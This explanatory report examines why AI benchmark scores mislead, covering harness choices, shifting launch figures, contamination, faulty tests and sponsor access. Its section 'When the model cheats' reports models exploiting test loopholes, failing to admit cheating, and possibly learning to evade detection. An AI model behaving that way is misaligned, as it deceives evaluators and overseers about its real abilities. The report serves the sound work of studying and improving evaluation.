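| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% | 26.9% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% | 18.1% |

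On OSWorld, OpenAI and Meta both gave Opus 5 a lower score than Anthropic did, which is consistent with bias against a competitor. But OpenAI used only the tasks that work offline, and it says it kept the benchmark's official settings instead of the modified tasks and grading in Anthropic's system card. On AutomationBench, Meta gave Opus 5 almost twice the score that Anthropic reported. Differences that large must come mainly from the test setup, and they don't always lower the competitor's score. OpenAI also used scores from Claude Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards, to represent Fable on two tests.

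Small leads in such tables mean very little. At launch, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.7% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) relays Anthropic's advice to distrust any lead under 3 points until testers have documented and matched the conditions.

### The two o3s

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, about four months before releasing it. It reported that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished, very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with OpenAI's funding. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). The model also did well on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, said that o3 had scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's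 $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation (quoted in Willison, 2024).

The o3 that customers received in April 2025 did much worse. It scored about 10% on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's own results, published two days after the release, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. On ARC-AGI-1, the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

Part of the explanation is that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview, as OpenAI confirmed in ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and it could interpret images. Only the preview had been trained directly on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. OpenAI also said that the amount of computation behind the preview's scores was not available in the product.

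Those changes are enough to explain the fall on ARC-AGI-1, because ARC Prize ran both models on its semi-private puzzles. But nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the new model and how much from the reduced computation. When ARC Prize tried the released o3 at high effort, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but the puzzles it finished first tended to be the easy ones, so ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard.

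The FrontierMath discrepancy may also have arisen because OpenAI and Epoch AI used different sets of problems. The best evidence for this comes from o3-mini, a smaller model with a similar discrepancy. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of the problems on the first attempt, at high effort and with a tool for running Python code. Epoch AI got 11%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI's suggestions that OpenAI may have used a stronger internal harness or more computation, or that the results may differ because Epoch AI used the full problem set. Epoch AI added, "We lack full insight into their methods."

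Voting or repeated attempts can't explain the 32%, because OpenAI specified that the score was for first attempts. More computation might, and there is some direct evidence for it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had the written reasoning from the high-scoring o3-mini run and described it as extremely long. The problem sets may also have differed. OpenAI's score on the hardest tier, 28%, was close to its overall score, whereas Epoch AI found that o3-mini at medium effort did much better on the easiest tier than on the others.

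Glazer also pointed out that OpenAI's December announcement had included two FrontierMath scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. The independent result was close to the lower score. Nothing suggests that the 25% was false, but Glazer didn't know what conditions had produced it and was fairly sure that the public couldn't get that performance from the model.

The higher score was a sound indication of where AI was heading. GPT-5.6 Sol, an ordinary commercial model, now scores 90.2% on a corrected version of the original three tiers. But the higher score was badly unrepresentative of o3, and OpenAI made the comparison harder by selling a different model under the same name.

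### Sixty-four votes for Grok 3

In February 2025 xAI reported that its new model Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics exam, and Grok 3 mini 90.8%. Each model attempted every question 64 times, and its most common answer was the one scored. Without this majority voting, Grok 3 scored 77.3%, according to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*.

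OpenAI objected that xAI's chart left out the 64-vote score of OpenAI's o3-mini-high (Inside Telecom, *xAI’s Grok 3 Sparks Debate Over AI Benchmarks*). The objection was fair, since voting had added 16 points to Grok 3's score and might have helped o3-mini-high as well. A customer who wanted the advertised accuracy would have had to ask each question 64 times. But OpenAI had itself made an uneven comparison the year before, when it set GPT-4o's score from a favourable prompt beside rivals' scores from a plainer one.

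### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its most famous score, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depended heavily on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out by experiment. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same plain interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories into summaries. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at every level of effort.

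| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
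| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the adapter, Astra scored higher at no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness, and for less money.

OpenAI had a good argument for using the adapter's settings, which were closer than the standard ones to what customers use. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) explains that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. With two settings that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

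Chollet largely agreed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings makes comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs.

The comparison with other models is much harder to defend. OpenAI's table listed Astra at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. Astra had run in OpenAI's harness, as a footnote mentioned, while the other two scores came from the standard one. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who co-wrote the July article, conceded in an online discussion on launch day that the comparison with Sol was not like for like. He said that OpenAI lacked the data for a fair comparison and that he expected Sol to score roughly 30% under Astra's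 conditions. A reader in the same discussion quoted a similar estimate from the launch post, but a later version of the post doesn't contain it.

OpenAI could have made a fair comparison by reporting the 62.7% that Astra scored on the standard harness, a result ARC Prize published on launch day. That was already twice Opus 5's score. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW makes the fair comparison between Astra and Sol, 62.7% against 7.8%, and admits that its own launch coverage had repeated the mismatched comparison.

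Opus 5 may also do far better with help. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 completed every level with another harness. The harness's makers were promoting their product, and it may have given Opus 5 more help than OpenAI's harness gave Astra. Even so, the 70-point gap between Astra and Opus 5 in OpenAI's table is little evidence of which model is better at these games.

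### The scores that changed after launch

Some of Astra's other scores changed during the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reconstructed the changes for Fortune from archived copies of the launch post. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time and then withdrew it. It first told Fortune that the cause was a bug in its publishing system, then that it was an internet outage, and finally that it could not disclose the reason but that the benchmark scores had nothing to do with it. OpenAI linked to the post on X at 3:32 p.m., but many readers still got an error message. Several scores had changed by the time the post was widely visible.

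| Score | 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | Fortune's report, September 4 | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench on recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

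All five scores eventually returned to their first values.

The FrontierMath changes look large because the test is small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, two of them public, which leaves 41 for scoring. Fable 5.1's score therefore went from 36 correct answers to 32, then 34, then back to 36. Astra's stayed at 40, or 97.6%. Astra's lead doubled from four problems to eight on the evening when most people first saw the post.

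The hallucination rate is harder to interpret. It seems to measure how often a model misstates its own capabilities, which is much narrower than how often it gets facts wrong. TNW reports that Astra's hallucination rate was 51% on Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. OpenAI also didn't say how many items its own test contained. Rates of 4.2% and 2% would mean about two errors and one on a 50-item test, but 42 and 20 on a 1,000-item test, where the difference would be harder to attribute to chance.

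Several changes made Astra look worse by comparison. On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, Fable 5.1's score rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5's from 54.5% to 56.4%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, two Claude models had scores of 42.0% and 52.3% in Marie's copy of the table, and 44.5% and 52.6% in a later version of the post.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance". This could explain most of the changes, but not why OpenAI reversed them. OpenAI has also given two different explanations for Sol's ExploitBench scores. It told Fortune that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. In a footnote to the later version, it instead attributes the 5.5% to the benchmark's limit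 of 300 turns, which it says real customers would not face. Astra scored 39.0% on the same test, which is about seven times the 5.5% in the table but only 3.4 times the 11.5% in the footnote.

The Dutch version of OpenAI's post shows Astra scoring 89.0% on FrontierMath's easier tiers, slightly below Sol's 90.2%. The later English version omits that row but shows Astra almost 8 points behind Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, where the Dutch version leaves out Astra's score. The two pages may be different drafts, though the missing FrontierMath row could also suggest that OpenAI removed an embarrassing result.

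### What a hurried launch explains

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that companies can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly, and that "it's better for their marketing". Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes. He said the model version, settings, harness and grading are all typically still changing in the last days before a launch.

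Chen's explanation fits how OpenAI works. Different research teams calculate different scores and send them to a central team, which can easily end up with an old number or a rival's score from the wrong source. OpenAI had made more obvious mistakes before. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* describes a chart from the August 2025 launch that gave o3's score of 69.1% a bar exactly as tall as GPT-4o's 30.8%. The mistake made GPT-5 look far ahead of o3, but anyone could see it, so it is unlikely to have been a deliberate deception.

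A hurried launch explains why scores change, but it gives no reason to expect the changes to favour the new model. Fortune's report gives nine initial changes to individual scores. Five are in the table above and two are the Claude models' gains on HealthBench Professional. In the other two, Astra's coding score rose from 57.7% to 57.9%, and its ARC-AGI-3 score rose from the 98.6% in a draft OpenAI had sent to journalists. Five of the nine changes made Astra look better beside other models and four made it look worse. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt Astra, a split at least that favourable would occur half the time. TNW thought the pattern ran "mostly one way", and the favourable changes did include the mathematics and hallucination scores, which were more prominent, but one launch is far too small a sample to establish a bias.

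The ARC-AGI-3 change has an innocent explanation. ARC Prize lists scores of 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI probably replaced the first with the second, in line with the rule under its own table that it reports the best score from any effort setting.

Haste can also produce bias without any intention to deceive. Suppose a team has an hour left before launch and two surprisingly bad scores, one for its own model and one for a rival's. It will probably investigate the first and publish the second. If it does this at every launch, its errors will tend to favour its own models. The company's commercial interest would still be partly responsible, because it determines the launch date and which scores look alarming.

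The mismatched harnesses are better evidence of a choice than the changing scores are. OpenAI had explained the effect of its settings five weeks earlier, so it knew that the 99.9% and 7.8% scores came from very different conditions. It left them side by side even after correcting other scores.

### Standards for reporting test conditions

Chen suggested that companies should state what changed whenever they revise a score. OpenAI already does something similar in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which opens with a dated list of revisions. But readers of the launch post needed an internet archive to discover that its scores had changed.

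A stricter reporting standard already exists for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) asks developers to report the exact model version, the number of test items and runs, the uncertainty, how testers got the model to perform at its best, and results under alternative conditions. Launch tables that followed these rules would have shown which version of o3 OpenAI tested in December 2024, how many items the hallucination test contained, and Astra's score in the standard harness.

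Developers' reports are incomplete even on the safety tests that STREAM covers. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before STREAM, against 23 criteria. At least one report fully met each of eight criteria, and at least one partly met each of another eight. None met the remaining seven, which include a full account of how testers elicited the model's performance. The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so typical practice was probably worse.

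One of their examples shows that the choice of test conditions can also make a model look less capable. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of virology troubleshooting in which the model picks one answer. In a harder format that the test's makers later recommended, where the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden a real increase in a potentially dangerous ability. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and the harder one had not yet been recommended when it published the report.

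For ordinary capability benchmarks, the nearest equivalent is the draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations that NIST published in January 2026. NIST took comments on it until the end of March, and developers are free to ignore it. In July, NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government testing bodies, excluded tests of AI agents from its best-practice document and referred readers to NIST's draft and other sources for advice on designing harnesses. Guidance is therefore least settled for agent tests, where the harness matters most to the results.

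Developers could also let outsiders run the launch tests. A company would hand over its model about a week before release, and an independent body would test it in both a standard harness and the company's own, then publish both scores on launch day. ARC Prize did almost this with Astra, and says it will report both scores from now on. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on questions their developers have not seen. But PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme will begin with models that interpret images, and companies choose whether to submit a model.

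An outside body would still need a way to check that the model it received was the one customers would get. It would also need a lot of money. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra cost about $358,000 in total, for one model on one benchmark. Developers are the obvious source of funding, and some already contribute. ARC Prize, for example, thanked OpenAI for the computing credits that helped it test the released version of o3. A testing body that relied on such help would have a reason to keep developers happy.

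## Training toward the test and paying for the test

Even a well-funded testing body with access to the exact model customers use could publish an inflated score if the model learned the test's answers during training. Running the test carefully doesn't remove that advantage. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions unaided and has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It will score 68% (all of the memorised fifth, plus 60% of the rest), and every independent tester who uses the same questions will also get about 68%.

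### Accident, practice and cheating

Developers can inflate benchmark scores without meaning to, because they train models on copies of the web, which contains public benchmarks, discussions of them and often their answers. When test material ends up in training data, researchers call it contamination.

Training a model on tasks similar to those in a test is usually deliberate and often reasonable. A company that wants its model to fix software bugs will train it on software bugs, some of which will resemble those in SWE-bench. Such training becomes tuning to the test, or benchmaxxing, when the developer chooses it more to raise a particular score than to improve the ability the score is meant to measure. A developer could also cheat by knowingly training its model on the test's answers.

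| Practice, from least to most intent | What outsiders can look for | Likely score on new questions of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental contamination | The model recites questions or solutions, or does much better on old questions than new ones | Lower |
| Practice on similar tasks | The model's lead shrinks when every model gets the same practice | Still high |
| Tuning to the test | The model does much worse on other tests of the same ability | Often still high |
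| Training on the answers | The same signs as accidental contamination, plus internal records or a witness | Lower |

Accidental contamination and deliberate training on the answers leave the same traces in a model, so the model alone can't show which happened.

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites an early example of a model doing better on old questions than on new ones. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, but none of ten recent ones. If the two sets were equally hard, the probability that all ten successes would fall among the older problems by chance would be less than 1 in 180,000. But the recent problems may have been harder, and a careful test would check that people found both sets equally difficult.

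Models have also scored higher on benchmark problems that resemble their training data. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the most and least similar problems on two older coding benchmarks. Some of that gap may arise because routine problems are both easier and more common on the web.

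New questions are much less useful for detecting practice, because a model that has practised on thousands of bug fixes will probably do well on a new one too.

### Giving every model the same practice

To account for unequal practice, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, trained 53 models on the same large set of practice questions before comparing their scores. If a model's lead came from earlier practice, it should shrink after this shared training.

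The study used two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). The practice set for MMLU contained about 100,000 multiple-choice questions, and the one for GSM8K contained about 600,000 mathematics examples. Even three passes through the larger set amounted to at most about 0.2% of the text each model had originally trained on.

Models trained with more computation generally score higher, so the researchers had to separate that effect from the effect of a model's age. They fitted this equation to the scores:

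A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is the model's score, C is the computation used in its original training, and r is the score it would get by guessing. c is the point where scores start to rise above guessing, α is how steeply they rise, and ε is noise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the newer models' lead over older models that used the same computation.

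| Comparison | Gap before equal practice | Gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 6.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 16.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Older models with and without added practice, MMLU | 9.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with and without added practice, GSM8K | 19.4 points | 1.6 points |

The newer models' lead almost disappeared. The last two rows show a check on the method. The researchers gave practice to a random half of the older models, which produced a lead similar to that of the newer models. They then gave both halves further practice, which removed the lead.

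They also looked at two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, that testers usually run without showing the model lettered choices. In that format, newer models had almost no lead over older ones. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice style, newer models led by 11 or 12 points. This suggests that newer models had become better at handling multiple-choice questions, not that they had memorised the answers.

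The experiment is strong evidence that practice distorted comparisons among those models. Scores still rose steadily with computation after the adjustment, so the experiment does not show that AI had stopped improving. The largest model had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and developers have since moved on to harder tests.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard practice for the test as misconduct. Their examples of models that used task-like data early in training include Olmo 1.7, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Commercial interest may encourage such practice, but it can't be the only cause.

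The method is hard to apply to the leading commercial models because it requires training them, which outsiders can't freely do with most of them. Practice material for long coding or office tasks is also expensive, and testers would have difficulty matching a developer's private stock of it.

Hardt (2025) explains in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that evaluators neither know nor control what a modern model trained on, which threatens the validity of rankings. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarised Hardt's position in October: benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults. The equal-practice experiment fits Hardt's position, since the raw scores were misleading but the researchers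 could still recover a fair comparison from them.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, took bugs from 12 open-source projects and graded each fix with the project's own tests, some of which rejected correct fixes. To address this, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. According to Ganhotra, scores on these 500 soon appeared regularly in launch posts and sales presentations.

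On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and it advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test were at fault, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

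They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 27.6% of the benchmark that OpenAI audited, and OpenAI chose problems that a model had struggled with. It found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. That is still well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI estimated earlier in *SWE-bench Verified*. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The leading model was already near that limit, and any model that had seen the official fixes could exceed it.

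OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answers. All three models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI published examples but not a count, so its results show that contamination existed but not how many points it added to scores.

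Contamination is also hard to separate from useful knowledge. On one problem, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced a setting that the hidden tests required. Remembering such release notes would also make a programmer better at the job, even though the benchmark was supposed to measure problem solving.

OpenAI had therefore created a popular test, done well on it, and then publicly disowned it. That counts against the idea that developers defend any test they do well on. But OpenAI gave up little, because leading scores had almost stopped rising and the test was no longer much use for advertising a new model.

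OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks in one review, and software engineers identified 249 in a separate review. The best score on the test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

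If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes may not involve contamination, because some broken tasks accept incomplete fixes. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions.

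OpenAI's second retreat fitted its commercial interest better than the first. Its GPT-5.5 had trailed Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro by more than 10 points. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the retraction, dated July 8, came as OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. The audit still looks sound, because five engineers reviewed each flagged task and Artificial Analysis had reached its decision independently. But Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, outsiders can't recalculate scores using only the sound tasks.

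Ganhotra found that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the memorisation problem in footnotes to coding scores when they launched GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and complains that they kept reporting the scores anyway. The footnotes are better than no disclosure, but readers would learn much more from Ganhotra's proposal to add a second score on whatever part of the benchmark is less affected by memorisation.

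### When the model cheats

A model can also inflate its score by using loopholes in a test, without any instruction from its developer. CAISI traces this to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for achieving a result. If using a loophole is an easier way to get the reward than doing the task as intended, training can reinforce the use of loopholes, and the model may then use them in a benchmark.

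In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and its estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted the attempts that involved cheating.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
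|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The middle estimate is uncertain because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several informative long tasks. Its upper limit, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

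OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication because METR had used confidential information. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Cheating can affect a whole table of scores, not just one model's. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Their average pass rate was 41.5%, but excluding passes that involved cheating lowered it to 26.1%, so more than a third of the apparent successes were invalid. Rerunning the test would not have revealed this, because the models could cheat again, so someone had to examine how they reached their answers.

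Asking models whether they cheated is unreliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives AISI's cheating rates over 475 runs per model as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Chance could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models.

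The security start-up Gray Swan found a much wider range among newer models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). The rates below for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from InternetUA (2026).

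| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates don't translate directly into inflated benchmark scores, since a failed attempt to cheat adds no points and other tests offer different opportunities to cheat. But their range suggests that developers can reduce cheating substantially if they try. Even if a developer didn't intend its model to cheat, it decides how hard to look for cheating before publishing a high score, and it has little commercial reason to look hard.

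METR warned in June that if future models showed much less misbehaviour, they might have learned to evade detection rather than to behave well.

### FrontierMath and its sponsor

A developer can also gain an advantage by paying for the test. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the questions and solutions to all but a planned set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

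Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding. It asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before December 20, when OpenAI announced o3 and its record FrontierMath score. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI disclosed the funding in a footnote in the fifth update of its paper, and that the footnote didn't mention OpenAI's access to the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that an AI company was the sponsor, though the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that.

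According to The Decoder, OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted the organisation "should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent". Elliot Glazer, its lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out problems.

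There is no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise not to train on the problems. But a developer with the answers can gain an advantage without training on them, by testing successive versions of a model and keeping the settings that score best. This is a form of tuning to the test. Epoch AI's account does not indicate whether OpenAI did this.

The held-out set was a sensible precaution, but it could easily miss an advantage on the open problems. If a model's true rate were 25% on all 300 problems, the gap between its scores on the 250 open problems and the 50 held-out ones would have a standard error of about 6.7 points, so chance could plausibly explain a gap smaller than about 13 points. The set also offers less protection now than it once did, because OpenAI has the held-out questions and its recent models can probably work out most of the answers.

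Privileged access to FrontierMath has not kept OpenAI in first place. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led on the benchmark. This shows that a developer could take the lead without the access OpenAI had, but it doesn't show whether that access raised OpenAI's own scores.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and to publish both without being asked. The current benchmark page states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. Readers can now discount the scores accordingly, which they could not do when the benchmark first appeared.

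Errors in FrontierMath's problems turned out to be a bigger issue than its funding. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On June 12, it released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The hardest tier alone lost 7 of its 50 problems.

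Scores rose after the correction, so the errors had probably made models look worse than they were, which is the opposite of what a sponsor would pay for. Scores from before and after June 2026 therefore can't be compared to measure progress.

The errors happen to provide a check on whether OpenAI's models had memorised the answer key. A model that had would have repeated the key's wrong answers and lost points when Epoch AI corrected them. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that scores rose across the board and rankings stayed broadly the same, which is mild evidence against memorisation. A problem-by-problem comparison would be much stronger evidence, because a model could have memorised some of the answers and still gained overall.

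### Public tests and private tests

Keeping questions secret helps prevent contamination but makes errors harder to find. Few outsiders could check FrontierMath's problems, and the errors survived for 19 months. Publishing the questions doesn't guarantee that faults will be reported quickly either. Anyone could read SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI still took 18 months to announce its faults.

Truong and colleagues recommend that a benchmark's makers keep its content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) private and publish its design (what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does).

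Their model is the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Its makers keep the live questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades. NIST similarly hides the images it uses to test face-recognition software but publishes its methods. By contrast, Stanford's HELM benchmark publishes nearly everything, so anyone can audit it, but developers can also train on it.

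Keeping a benchmark's scoring weights secret also changes where a developer has reason to put its effort. A developer that knows coding counts for most of a score can focus on coding, but it has to prepare for both possibilities if it knows only that the weights will be one of two sets. Truong and colleagues cite economic models in which this kind of uncertainty produces a better spread of effort, though the result depends on assumptions, such as whether extra effort goes into gaming the test or into real improvement.

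Keeping test questions private requires an owner people can trust. Scale AI runs private tests under the name SEAL and also supplies training data to developers. Truong and colleagues warn that its clients' models may have been trained on material that resembles the tests, even if no question leaks. Outsiders can't see the questions, so they have no good way to rule this out.

Private questions don't stay private for long either. To test a commercial model, an evaluator usually has to send every question to the developer's servers, where the company could record and keep it. Truong and colleagues therefore want evaluators to replace questions regularly and restrict access to them.

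Developers' internal tests give readers the least protection. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", a benchmark whose content and design were private. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI gave no scores for other companies' models and did not describe what the test contained or how anyone had checked it.

Competitions avoid some of these difficulties. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) argues for giving them much more weight in judging models, because they can present every entrant with new questions. The organisers can publish the questions afterwards, when leaks no longer matter, and let outsiders look for mistakes. But next year's questions may be easier or harder, so a series of competitions is better at showing who leads than how fast AI is improving.

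## Claims of discoveries and of AGI

Competition organisers can grade every entrant because they know the right answers. Nobody has an answer key for an unproved theorem or an unknown enzyme, so readers need another way to judge a developer's announcement that its AI has discovered something. They can ask four questions:

1. Is the result correct?
2. Is it new?
3. How much did people contribute?
4. Is it typical of the system?

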